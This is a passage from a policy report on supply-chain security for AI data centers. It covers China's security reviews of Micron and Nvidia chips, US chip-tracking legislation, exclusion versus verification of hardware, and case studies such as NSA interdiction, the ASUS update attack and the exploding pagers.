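The legal basis was the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, which requires such operators to submit for review any purchases that could affect national security. China set up its current review system in April 2020, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). The 13 ministries and agencies involved, including the Ministry of State Security, can also call for a review, which a central commission on cyberspace must approve.

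The CAC said it had found relatively serious security problems, but it didn't name a product, a flaw or a test, so nobody outside the review can tell whether the inspectors found anything. The concern is more plausible for Micron's solid-state drives, which have their own processors and firmware, than for its plain memory chips, which have no obvious way to send data out of a computer.

Because of the decision, some infrastructure operators had to remove Micron chips from their supply chains, and Geopolitechs reports that other Chinese companies also became very cautious about dealing with Micron. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Micron would stop supplying server chips to data centers in China because the business had never recovered.

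### State offices and state-funded data centers

In March 2024 the Financial Times reported that Chinese guidelines issued the previous December steer government offices away from Intel and AMD processors, Microsoft's Windows and foreign database software. Agencies above the township level were to choose "safe and reliable" products from approved lists. The first list of processors had 18 entries, all from Chinese companies, including Huawei and Phytium. The Wall Street Journal described a separate, secret 2022 directive, known as Document 79, for state-owned companies to replace foreign software by 2027.

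Companies seeking a place on the approved list must give a state testing agency their code and development records, which provides some assurance. But the most important criterion is how much of the design, development and production takes place in China. Some of the approved processors use Intel's x86 architecture, so the list doesn't exclude American technology altogether.

China's order most relevant to AI, reported by Reuters in November 2025, required state-funded data centers to stop using foreign AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any they had installed or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case. Reuters couldn't establish whether the order applied nationwide. The 30% threshold made the order cheaper to carry out than America's rip-and-replace program, since most of the affected buildings weren't yet in use.

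### What China alleged about the H20

The H20 is a GPU that Nvidia designed to comply with US limits on exports to China. The Trump administration blocked its export to China in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July. Two weeks later, on July 31, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks", Fortune (2025) reported.

In a statement translated in heise's *"Sophisticated" backdoors* (2025), the CAC said that serious security problems in Nvidia's chips had recently come to light. It pointed out that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking features, and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was "mature". The CAC didn't name the experts, and heise knew of no confirmation of what they supposedly said.

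The most likely source of the CAC's claim is a Reuters article from May 2025. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who once designed chips, told Reuters that much of the technology for tracking chips was already built into Nvidia's products, and independent experts agreed. Foster also wanted to stop chips from starting up without a proper export license. If the CAC was relying on this article, it had evidence that Nvidia could build such controls, but not that the H20 contained them.

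Chinese state media then made the accusation more forcefully. People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, ran a commentary titled "Nvidia, how can I trust you?", according to Macao News. On August 10, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV said the H20 was unsafe, outdated and bad for the environment (The Express Tribune's *Nvidia H20 chips ‘unsafe for China’, says Chinese state media* (2025)).

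The CCTV account gave some technical details, which Futu News republished in English. It suggested that the chip's power management could cut the voltage after 500 hours of use, or that its startup firmware could check its location or authorization before letting it run. Both designs are feasible, but the article didn't show that anyone had found a shutdown function in the chip. MLex (2025) reported that another analysis, in an outlet tied to the CAC, warned of surveillance, data theft and interference with AI development.

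Nvidia denied the accusation the same day it was summoned, then published a longer reply titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company argued that a built-in kill switch would help hackers. It cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip designed to guarantee the US government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. Nvidia also distinguished optional software that the customer controls from a permanent function in the hardware.

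A reader of *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quoted Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist, who doubted the accusation because it lacked detail. Nvidia's denial doesn't settle the matter either, because the company keeps most of its firmware secret and can change it with an update. Outsiders therefore have to trust Nvidia about much of what the chip does, as Huawei's customers had to trust Huawei.

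### Tracking, shutdown and backdoors

The CAC's statement ran together functions that work differently and pose different risks.

A location check can use the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside the chip, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be no more than 1,000 kilometers away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer without extracting the key.

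The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). At fiber speed, that corresponds to a timing error of about a third of a millisecond. This accuracy is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not to find a particular building. A chip with no outside connection can't reply, and the lack of a reply doesn't reveal where it is.

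A remote shutdown function has to act on the chip as well as report on it. Readers of Schneier's post doubted that a command could reach a GPU inside an isolated data center. A chip designed to stop unless it regularly receives a signed renewal would avoid that problem. But its owner would soon notice the requirement, while a hidden timer, like the hypothetical one in the CCTV account, would give no warning.

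A backdoor is any secret means of access to a chip. It could be used to report the chip's location, shut it down or copy a model's weights. A location check that the maker discloses is neither a backdoor nor tampering. But firmware could easily refuse to start a chip that fails its location check, so Chinese officials have some reason to worry about where American tracking rules could lead. Any remote function also gives hackers something new to attack. Nvidia and the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) have both raised this objection.

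### The Chip Security Act

Much of the dispute stems from the Chip Security Act, an American bill introduced in May 2025 to stop smugglers from getting advanced chips into China. The original version would have made the Commerce Department require location verification on exported chips within 180 days of the bill becoming law. A later draft let companies comply through inspections, their own attestations or signals from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Of these, only the signals would require a new function in the chip or its software.

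The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could do it.

As of December 4, 2026, the act was close to passing but not yet law. The day before, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott had agreed to attach it and two other export-control bills to the annual defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional negotiators needed no further approvals after his. Under the act, the Commerce Department would have to make companies either track the location of the advanced AI chips they export or monitor the inventory. One of the other bills would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

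Nvidia has started doing some of this itself. On November 30 it said it would require neoclouds (newer companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the location and identity of GPUs. The software already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). It estimates their location from server data and communication delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement will start.

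Fleet Intelligence is not a kill switch, but Nvidia's 2025 defense relied partly on the idea that its monitoring software was optional, and for these customers it no longer will be. The software can also check cryptographically that a GPU is genuine and unaltered, which is useful to an owner worried about tampering. A Chinese regulator could reasonably consider it a surveillance tool, even though an American data center might install it for its own protection.

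### Import licenses for the H200

China sent companies notices discouraging use of Nvidia's H20 chip, especially for government or national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). It never formally banned the chip. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D.

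President Trump then allowed sales of the H200, a much more powerful GPU, in return for a 25% share of the revenue. Beijing held most of them back. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

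By August, China was granting import licenses case by case, and ByteDance and Tencent had received their first deliveries. Each company's American license was understood to allow up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Hong Kong, the obvious alternative, doesn't have enough electricity to run them, Tom's Hardware reported in *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission, according to a Reuters report summarized in ServerNews' *Таможня не даёт добро* (2026).

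On November 17, Nvidia said it would stop selling H200s in China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nobody has said publicly what will happen to the chips in Hong Kong.

### Comparing the evidence

Distinguishing between being able to spy, being willing to spy and actually spying is as useful for judging China's accusations as for judging those against Huawei.

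| Accused company | Ability | Willingness | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Strong evidence, including an internal audit at a Dutch phone company | Chinese law and political pressure; no published order to the company | An anonymous account of a malicious update in Australia |
| Nvidia | Writes and updates its GPUs' firmware | US lawmakers openly seek tracking; Nvidia publicly opposed kill switches | None published |
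| Micron | Some products contain firmware | None published about the company | None published |

China's published case against American hardware is weaker than the case against Huawei, mainly because it includes no inspection results. Britain described Huawei's flaws in enough detail for other engineers to argue about them, while the CAC has published nothing comparable about Micron or the H20. China's case is much closer in strength to the one against the Chinese transceiver makers that the FCC may ban, since nobody has publicly shown that those companies tampered with anything either.

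Gilding's argument that a buyer shouldn't have to wait for proof applies equally to a Chinese ministry buying American GPUs. The worry is about what Washington could make Nvidia do, so the company's own opposition to kill switches doesn't resolve it. American companies can fight such demands in court, but that offers limited reassurance to a foreign government, which would probably never learn of a secret demand.

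### Security, domestic chips and bargaining

Beijing probably has several motives, which vary by measure. The security explanation fits the rules for state offices best. Ten days before the summons, the Ministry of State Security warned that foreign chips might contain backdoors and suggested Chinese chips for sensitive posts, according to Geopolitechs. The H20 notices were also strictest for government and security work, where a backdoor would do the most harm.

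Security concerns explain the H200 rules less well. If officials believed that Nvidia's chips contained a kill switch, it would be odd to let ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's most important AI developers, use them. Officials may have judged the risk acceptable for private companies, as Washington does when it lets American companies buy Chinese transceivers. But keeping most of the chips in Hong Kong would protect the market for Chinese chips on the mainland without making the H200s any safer for either company.

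Other evidence also suggests that China wants to help its own chipmakers. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said Beijing allowed limited H200 purchases to relieve a shortage of computing power for training while still aiming for self-sufficiency. The order on state-funded data centers guarantees customers for Chinese chips. Cambricon, one of the companies that benefits, reported in August 2025 that its revenue had grown by more than 4,000%, though from a very low base, according to ETO's *NVIDIA's H20s under scrutiny* (2025).

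The argument that China uses these restrictions to bargain rests mostly on their timing. *For Nvidia* (Chen, 2025) notes that the summons came days after trade talks in Stockholm. The Micron review followed American restrictions on Chinese memory makers and led to direct talks between senior American politicians and the Chinese government. Micron was also a convenient target, because Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea could supply similar chips. The White House said in November 2025 that China had agreed to end several investigations of American chip companies as part of the trade truce. Those were mainly competition and trade cases, but Beijing's willingness to trade them away gives more reason to suspect that its security reviews are negotiable too. The same suspicion applies to the American data center measure that the Commerce Department shelved after the truce.

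### Standards and inspection

Restrictions on both sides make it harder for engineers to agree on common designs. In 2019, after the United States put Huawei on the Entity List, the engineering association IEEE briefly barred Huawei employees from reviewing IEEE papers. The Commerce Department later allowed American companies to share some technology with Huawei in standards bodies. In 2025 a Chinese industry group published UBIOS, a standard for startup firmware meant to replace UEFI, which most of the world's servers use. Separate standards could stop one flaw from affecting both countries' machines, but fewer outside experts would check each one for mistakes.

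Inspection has also become harder. Microsoft opened a center in Beijing in 2016 where officials could examine its source code, but the later guidelines still pushed Windows out of government offices. A company that expects to be excluded whatever inspectors find has little reason to show them its code, especially if it suspects they will pass any flaws to an intelligence service. US export controls can also prevent an American chipmaker from giving Chinese inspectors the design information they need.

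The United States has become warier of Chinese testing too. In May 2025 the FCC voted to stop recognizing test laboratories that foreign adversaries own or control. This rule is sensible for checking American imports, but it means neither government is likely to accept the other's test results. If the two countries ever agreed to limit AI development, they would need to check each other's clusters, which would be much easier if both sides had examined the hardware.

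## Trusted supply for high-security AI data centers: exclusion or verification

Buyers who expect a powerful state to attack their cluster can try to avoid tampered hardware through exclusion or verification. Exclusion means rejecting products because of who made them or where they were made, as vendor and location restrictions do. Verification means asking for assurance about the products themselves. Proposals for the most secure AI data centers mostly favor verification, while the rules governments enforce today are mostly exclusions.

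### From RAND's security levels to purchasing requirements

RAND's 2024 report set out five security levels, defined by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 criminal gangs, level 4 the ordinary operations of the most capable states, and level 5 the operations those states care about most. The levels are advice that no AI company has to follow. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists those that involve suppliers: the equipment and services a developer uses, outside code, and vendors with access to its information.

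The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues sets out detailed requirements for level 5. It assumes an adversary with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to prepare and up to $1 billion to spend. Under the draft, a developer would keep an inventory of its suppliers, ranked by how critical they are, and assess them continuously. Its contracts would extend security requirements to subcontractors, and it would examine suppliers down to the fourth and fifth tiers. This would be demanding, because a single rack design draws on more than 350 factories.

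The draft would require chipmakers to guard against tampering during design, manufacturing and integration. The sample tests on delivery would check that an AI chip can prove its identity, keep the host computer out of its memory and reject unsigned firmware. The inspections before first use would presumably cover spares too. The draft relies mainly on evidence about products, but the NIST controls it builds on also mention foreign ownership and developers' citizenship. A buyer could therefore follow the draft and still exclude Chinese companies.

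Today's hardware can't meet all of these requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs depend on the host processor for some of their memory protection, and commercial chip security generally assumes that the attacker has no physical access to the machine. Chipmakers need years to add the missing features, so buyers have to ask for them before the design is finished. Chipmakers are likely to respond only to the largest buyers.

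The draft isn't binding either, but people who write official guidance are paying attention to it. For a July 2026 workshop, NIST (2026) scheduled talks on the level 5 draft, a RAND standard for level 3, and a framework from its own Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Some secrets are hard to protect by checking hardware. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the levels to techniques for improving AI systems and finds 44 ways to steal them. Someone can give away such a technique in a short conversation, which inspecting servers will not prevent.

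### What US policy asks for

In January 2025 President Biden ordered agencies to offer federal land for AI data centers. Developers would have had to plan for supply chain security and use some American-made chips. President Trump revoked the order that July, before anyone had built a data center under it. His AI Action Plan, published the same day, called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers used by the military and intelligence agencies. It also recommended keeping foreign adversaries' technology out of the computing, energy and telecom systems behind American AI. The plan thus supported both verification and exclusion, but agencies still had to turn its recommendations into rules.

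NIST's 2026 draft on AI data centers covers hardware supply chain threats, but it is voluntary guidance for private companies. The closest to a binding requirement is Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026. According to Eclypsium, which sells products for complying with it, the section orders a security framework for the AI technology that the Pentagon acquires, covering counterfeit parts and tampering. The framework would bind AI companies and the firms that host their models only through their Pentagon contracts. A developer without such a contract could build a cluster for its most valuable model without having to meet any federal security standard for the hardware.

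In a paper published by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, Nevo argues that market forces won't fix this and proposes a national program to reach level 5. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank IAPS, recommends that governments map the Chinese components in AI data centers and then stop depending on them. The mapping would be useful under either approach, because a buyer can't exclude or test a part it doesn't know about.

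### Conditions on data centers abroad

The United States can deny GPUs to foreign AI companies, which gives it more power over some of them than over its own. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. The New York Times reported that the deal included a security arrangement, negotiated with the US government, under which G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations. G42 had used Huawei hardware, and its chief executive had said in late 2023 that the company couldn't work with both sides.

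In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements. The department published few details, so it isn't clear whether the requirements cover factories, shipping or spare parts.

These conditions bind the companies in practice, since a company that broke them could lose its supply of GPUs. But officials designed them mainly to keep American technology from reaching China. Removing a Huawei switch also removes one way for Beijing to get into the cluster, but it doesn't show that the replacement, or a rack that has just crossed several borders, is free of tampering.

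### How verification works

The simplest check is a parts list, which helps an operator find a suspect component but won't reveal a secret swap.

Signed firmware gives stronger evidence. The vendor computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the firmware and signs it with a secret key. The device holds the matching public key and runs only firmware with a valid signature. A factory worker or a thief in a warehouse can't forge that signature. But the vendor can sign anything, and so can an attacker inside the vendor. The malicious SolarWinds update, for example, had a genuine signature.

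Attestation shows what a device is running. As in a location check, the buyer sends the device a random number. The device uses its built-in key to sign the number together with hashes of its firmware, and the buyer compares the hashes with reference values from the vendor. Because the number is new each time, a fake device can't replay an old answer. Cybersecurity News advises companies to accept new GPU trays only if they pass such a check.

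Attestation covers only the parts that have keys or that a trusted part measures, so an extra chip soldered to the board can go unnoticed. The buyer also has to trust whoever put the keys in the chips. In 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue extracted attestation keys from up-to-date Intel processors by attaching a homemade device costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory. An attacker with such a key can make a compromised machine look genuine. The attack requires physical access, which anyone who intercepts a shipment has.

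Open designs let outsiders look for backdoors and mistakes. For example, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have developed Caliptra, a public design for the part of a chip that holds its identity key. A buyer can check software by compiling the published code and comparing the result with what the device runs, as Britain tried to do with Huawei. But a public chip design doesn't prove that the factory followed it.

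The remaining option is to take products apart. Inspectors can X-ray a board without harming it, but to check a chip they have to grind it away layer by layer and photograph each layer. Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy tested this in 2023 by comparing photographs of four chips against slightly altered design files, and they found 37 of 40 differences. The three they missed were all in the most advanced chip, made with a 28-nanometer process, and current GPUs have far smaller features. Inspectors also need the design files, which chipmakers guard closely, and they learn nothing certain about the chips they didn't destroy.

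| Measure | Vendor under orders | Factory insider | Interception | Updates and maintenance | Accidental flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts list | No | No | No | No | Helps find known ones |
| Signed firmware | No | Partly | Stops altered firmware, not added chips | Stops forged updates only | No |
| Attestation | No | Partly | Mostly | Shows which version is running | Reveals outdated firmware |
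| Open design and matching builds | Partly | Partly | Only with attestation | Partly | Yes, if experts look |
| Destructive inspection of samples | If many units are altered | If many units are altered | Unlikely | No | Finds some |
| Excluding a distrusted vendor | Yes, for that vendor | Only at that vendor | No | Only from that vendor | Depends on the replacement |

Some products advertised as verification check the supplier rather than the hardware. TIA's *Securing Converged Data Center Infrastructure Through Supply Chain Trust* reports that a data center tender in Paraguay cited the trade association's own supply chain standard, which covers how a supplier manages security. A supplier with good procedures is less likely to ship a tampered server, but its certificate doesn't show whether a particular server has been tampered with.

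### Europe's attempt to make exclusion mandatory

The European Union has spent six years trying to agree on how much weight to give a supplier's nationality. Its non-binding 5G toolbox, published in January 2020, recommended that governments assess suppliers' exposure to foreign interference, keep high-risk suppliers out of sensitive parts of the network, and use technical measures such as certification.

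EU governments have used their powers to restrict or exclude 5G suppliers unevenly. By June 2023, only ten of the 27 member states had used them. Sweden banned Huawei and ZTE from 5G in October 2020 and gave operators until January 2025 to remove the two companies' equipment. Germany did not reach an agreement with its operators until 2024. They have until the end of 2026 to remove Chinese components from the network core and until the end of 2029 to replace the Chinese software that manages their antennas. Austrian networks still contain Chinese components, and the operator Magenta Telekom points out that the national regulator approved them (Xinhua's *Austrian operators warn of costs, long timelines* (2026)).

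On January 20, 2026, the European Commission proposed a new Cybersecurity Act that would make the earlier guidelines binding on every member state (Kara, 2026, *EU's Evolving Governance of High-Risk Telecom Technology*). The Commission or any three governments could start the process by requesting a risk assessment, which would take up to six months (Access Partnership, *Protecting the ICT supply chain*). The Commission could then designate a whole country as a serious risk and treat suppliers under that country's control as high-risk.

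The criteria closely resemble the legal case against Huawei. DLA Piper's *EU Commission looks to strengthen EU cybersecurity resilience and capabilities* (2026) lists laws requiring companies to report flaws to the authorities before any known exploitation, a lack of effective courts, and attacks by hackers based in the country. China's two-day reporting rule fits the first criterion almost exactly.

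Under the EU's proposed Cybersecurity Act 2, high-risk suppliers would lose access to EU funding, standard-setting and public contracts, according to Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026). Mobile operators would have at most 36 months to remove these suppliers' components from key parts of their networks. CMS's *The CSA2 digital sovereignty or protectionism* argues that the proposal gives too little weight to technical criteria and notes that high-risk suppliers couldn't obtain EU security certificates. A Huawei product couldn't be certified however well it did in tests, so exclusion would prevent verification. The draft lets suppliers seek exemptions with clear evidence, but it is hard to imagine what evidence could show that Beijing will never give a company an order.

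Armangau (2026) reported for Euronews that the proposal covers data centers and cloud services. But the 36-month limit applies to mobile networks, so officials would have to identify the key equipment in data centers before the law could force an AI company to remove anything.

Governments resisted almost immediately. By May, several had entered formal reservations about how the law would identify high-risk suppliers, and some had asked the Council's lawyers whether the EU had chosen the right legal basis (Council of the European Union, *Progress report*, 2026). In July, many wanted more national control over the decisions (Tar, *EU govts want revised cybersecurity supply-chain rules to give them more control*, 2026). They have also proposed a more flexible removal deadline that accounts for the level of risk and the available alternatives (Telecompaper, *EU states call for flexible deadline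 to remove risky suppliers*).

In late November, Politico reported that the governments had dropped the power to designate countries because they feared Chinese retaliation. *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (Kitson, 2026) adds that regulators would keep the power to ban or remove individual companies' equipment. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) also predicts that Huawei will remain exposed. As of early December 2026, the proposal was not law, and the governments still had to agree on a text with the European Parliament.

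Assessing vendors company by company would bring Europe little closer to verification, because regulators would still be judging the maker rather than the hardware. They would also have to repeat the work for every brand and subsidiary. But they would have more room to treat a maker of radio equipment differently from a maker of simple parts than they would under a single judgment about all of China.

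### The case for each approach

Exclusion works best against a vendor that acts for a hostile government, because most checks rely on that vendor's own records and signatures. Exclusion also requires no laboratory or access to secret designs, so a company with a small security team can do it.

Excluding a vendor can be very expensive once its equipment is in place. Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency with an interest in the subject, quotes an estimate from the mobile industry's trade body that replacing Chinese equipment could cost European operators up to €40 billion. Drei, an Austrian operator that is already installing an Ericsson core network, expects to pay several hundred million euros to replace equipment at several thousand sites. The chief executives of 17 European operators warned that removal could use up the money for building 5G and 6G networks (Science and Technology Daily's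 *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026)). Operators would have to pay for the replacements, so the figures from them and their trade body are probably high. A frontier cluster that hasn't been built yet avoids most of this cost if another vendor can supply the parts, which is usually possible for switches but may take years for the fastest optical transceivers.

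The argument for verification is that banning a list of vendors doesn't stop a capable state from getting into a cluster by other routes. Verification also gives honest suppliers a way to show that they can be trusted. Magenta's spokeswoman made this argument when she asked for clear security requirements, effective controls and objective certification instead of a blanket exclusion based on origin.

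The weakness of verification is that good checks are scarce. Vendors have to cooperate, few laboratories can take apart an advanced chip, and expensive GPUs stand idle while the buyer waits for results. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, a one-week delay to a cluster of 100,000 GPUs costs about $34 million. Buyers under that pressure will be tempted to accept hardware that fails a check.

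Exclusion and verification work better together, because exclusion is strong against a vendor acting on a government's orders, where verification is weakest, and verification protects against tampering by insiders and interception of shipments. It makes sense to exclude a company when a hostile government can command it, its product handles sensitive data or can stop the cluster, and it can still change the firmware after delivery. Everything else with firmware needs verification, whatever the vendor's nationality. Sample testing is enough for bare boards and capacitors.

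A buyer can also design a system so that no single supplier has to be trustworthy. The SL5 draft requires two encryption devices from different makers, in series, on every link between sites. A spy would then have to compromise both to read the traffic. Sabotage is easier, however, because disabling either device cuts the link.

### Buying a switch

Suppose an AI developer wants to buy 500 switches from an American company for a new cluster. Each contains a switching chip that Broadcom designed and TSMC made in Taiwan. A Taiwanese contract manufacturer builds the switches in Vietnam on Chinese circuit boards, and some of its firmware engineers work in Shenzhen. The developer plans to plug Innolight transceivers into the switches.

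Under exclusion, the buyer asks which companies made the switches and their parts, and where. The brand is American, and the supplier confirms that there are no HiSilicon chips inside. A ban on Chinese-made switches would allow them because final assembly is in Vietnam. A ban on all foreign-made switches would exclude them, probably along with most of the alternatives. The transceivers are legal today but wouldn't be under a ban on Innolight. The paperwork might take a few weeks, and it wouldn't mention the engineers in Shenzhen or show that someone had opened a crate in a warehouse.

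Under verification, the buyer starts checking before it signs the contract. It asks for a parts list, source code and a reproducible build, and prefers an operating system with public code, such as SONiC, which Microsoft originally developed. It also asks who can sign firmware and where those people work, which is how it learns about the engineers in Shenzhen. It can then require that engineers elsewhere review their changes and that the signing key stay outside China.

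Before shipping, the vendor records each switch's identity and firmware hashes and sends these records to the buyer separately from the switches. On arrival, technicians run the attestation check on all 500 switches, reinstall the operating system from their own build and X-ray a few dozen boards. They also send five switches to be taken apart. If someone altered only ten of the 500, there is about a 10% chance that the five include an altered one, so this step mainly protects against changes made to the whole batch. At an assumed $50,000 each, the five switches cost $250,000. A day's delay to the cluster would cost much more, so the buyer should get the first switches early and test them while the building is under construction.

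Spares go through the same checks and are then kept in a locked store. Technicians test each update on a spare switch before installing it on the others, and the vendor gets no remote access. The buyer can't count on detecting a bad switch later from its traffic. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that training clusters move so much data internally that inspecting it in transit is less useful than in an ordinary data center.

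The buyer still can't check the Broadcom chip, because its design is secret and its features are too small for most laboratories to inspect. The buyer has to trust Broadcom and TSMC, so even the most careful verification ends in a judgment about who made the product.

An otherwise identical switch from a Chinese company could pass every one of these tests. The buyer should still reject it, because the company could later sign a malicious update and other suppliers exist. The Innolight transceivers are a harder decision, because replacements are scarce and the modules can do less harm. A sensible buyer might accept them for now if it encrypts the links, tests the firmware and keeps enough modules from a second maker to restart the most important training run.

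## How much the restrictions reduce the risk of tampering

How much a restriction lowers the risk of tampering depends on which routes attackers would use. A ban on distrusted vendors would probably not have stopped any of four compromises with good public evidence, and a location restriction would have helped only in unusual conditions. These four exclude the compromise of Supermicro boards that Bloomberg reported in 2018, because those reports are disputed.

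### Four compromises and how they happened

The American operation to tamper with equipment in transit is well documented because the people who ran it wrote about it. In the internal article *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an NSA manager explained that staff diverted servers and routers to a secret site, installed a "beacon implant" that would later contact the agency, then repacked the equipment and sent it on. One beacon contacted the agency after several months, and the agency used it to explore the customer's network. The manager ranked such operations among the hacking unit's most productive.

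The article doesn't identify any products, as Cisco pointed out in its reply, but Schneier (2015), in *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception*, noted that photographs showed NSA employees opening a Cisco box. A target that refused American brands would have avoided that box, but the NSA didn't need the maker's help and could have altered any brand it could intercept in transit. A location restriction would have worked only if it kept the equipment in friendly territory for the whole journey. Cisco responded by sending some equipment to fake addresses, so that a spy looking for a particular customer's parcel wouldn't recognize it.

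In 2018, attackers sent malicious updates through the update tool of ASUS, a Taiwanese computer maker that also sells AI servers. The attack became public in 2019. Kaspersky (2019), the Russian company whose own software the Commerce Department later banned, found that the updates carried genuine ASUS signatures. The attackers had probably copied the signing certificates or taken over a computer on ASUS's network that held them. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2019-007* (2019) estimated that the attack may have affected about 500,000 computers and noted that the same tool also updates firmware.

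The malicious code did almost nothing on most of those computers. It compared the network adapter's identification number with a list of targets, and Kaspersky recovered more than 600 of the numbers on that list. An operator who tested the update on a spare machine would have seen nothing wrong unless that machine was on the list. ASUS wasn't a distrusted vendor, and the location of its factories made no difference to an attack on its update system.

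In September 2024, pagers and then walkie-talkies belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese militant group, exploded across Lebanon. The attacks killed 39 people and wounded more than 3,400, according to *How Hezbollah was fooled into purchasing explosive pagers* (2024), a Reuters investigation published by The Times of Israel. Two retired Israeli agents told CBS that Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency, had used shell companies, including one in Hungary, to trick the Taiwanese company Gold Apollo into a partnership (Superville, 2024, *Former agents explain how Israel got its exploding pager plan to work*).

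Gold Apollo had licensed its brand to people who wanted to design their own pager. The agents also created web shops and forum posts about the pager's unusual battery for buyers to find if they researched it. Hezbollah put the pagers through airport security scanners, but they raised no alarm because the explosive and detonator contained no metal.

This was a pure case of the vendor route, since the hostile state controlled the seller. Yet a ban on that state's own vendors would have allowed the pagers, just as it would have allowed Crypto AG's machines. Reuters couldn't establish where the pagers came from, so it is unclear whether a location restriction would have caught them, and Mossad could presumably have forged paperwork about their origin too. Measuring the product was more promising, because the battery held far less energy than its weight implied. Hezbollah noticed that the battery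 drained quickly but kept handing out pagers. An AI company is easier to fool in one respect, because in a shortage it may buy transceivers or spare parts from a seller it has never used before.

The fourth case is Salt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers who have broken into phone companies and other networks around the world since at least 2021. NSA, CISA and FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), an advisory that agencies from a dozen other countries joined, lists publicly known flaws in products from Cisco, Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks. All three are American companies that nobody had banned. Investigators hadn't seen the hackers use a previously unknown flaw, but the agencies still had large gaps in what they knew about how the hackers first got in.

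Cisco's researchers gave flaws a smaller role. They found one incident that involved an old Cisco flaw and said the hackers had used valid logins in all the others they had investigated, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Cisco has an interest in blaming stolen passwords, but both accounts may be right because the investigators saw different incidents. Neither account involves a backdoor installed at a factory.

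Morrison Foerster notes that US officials cited Salt Typhoon when they restricted foreign-made consumer routers. American brands make many of their products abroad, so a restriction on where routers are made could in principle have excluded some of the ones the hackers used. But an identical router made in Texas would have run the same software and had the same flaw.

Salt Typhoon also shows how an ordinary flaw can lead to tampering. Once inside, the hackers often modified routers to keep their access, and the advisory recommends that operators check the firmware for alterations.

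| Compromise | Route | Vendor restriction | Location restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA interception of network equipment | Interception in transit | No, the agency could alter other brands | Only if the whole journey was in friendly territory |
| ASUS updates | Updates | No, ASUS was not distrusted | No |
| Pagers in Lebanon | Seller controlled by a hostile state | No, the brand was Taiwanese | Unclear |
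| Salt Typhoon | Ordinary flaws and stolen logins | No | No, the same software runs on machines made anywhere |

The four operations are a harsh and not entirely fair test of the restrictions. The United States and Israel carried out two of them, and American bans were never meant to stop those countries. American phone companies also had little Huawei equipment, partly because of earlier restrictions, so Chinese hackers had to get in another way. Outside the four, a vendor restriction would have prevented the malicious Huawei update reported in Australia, if that report is true, and the remote shutdown of inverters by their foreign manufacturer. The four cases are good evidence that capable states have other ways in, but we can't tell from them how often a distrusted vendor would have helped its government if nobody had excluded it.

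### The dispute over country of origin

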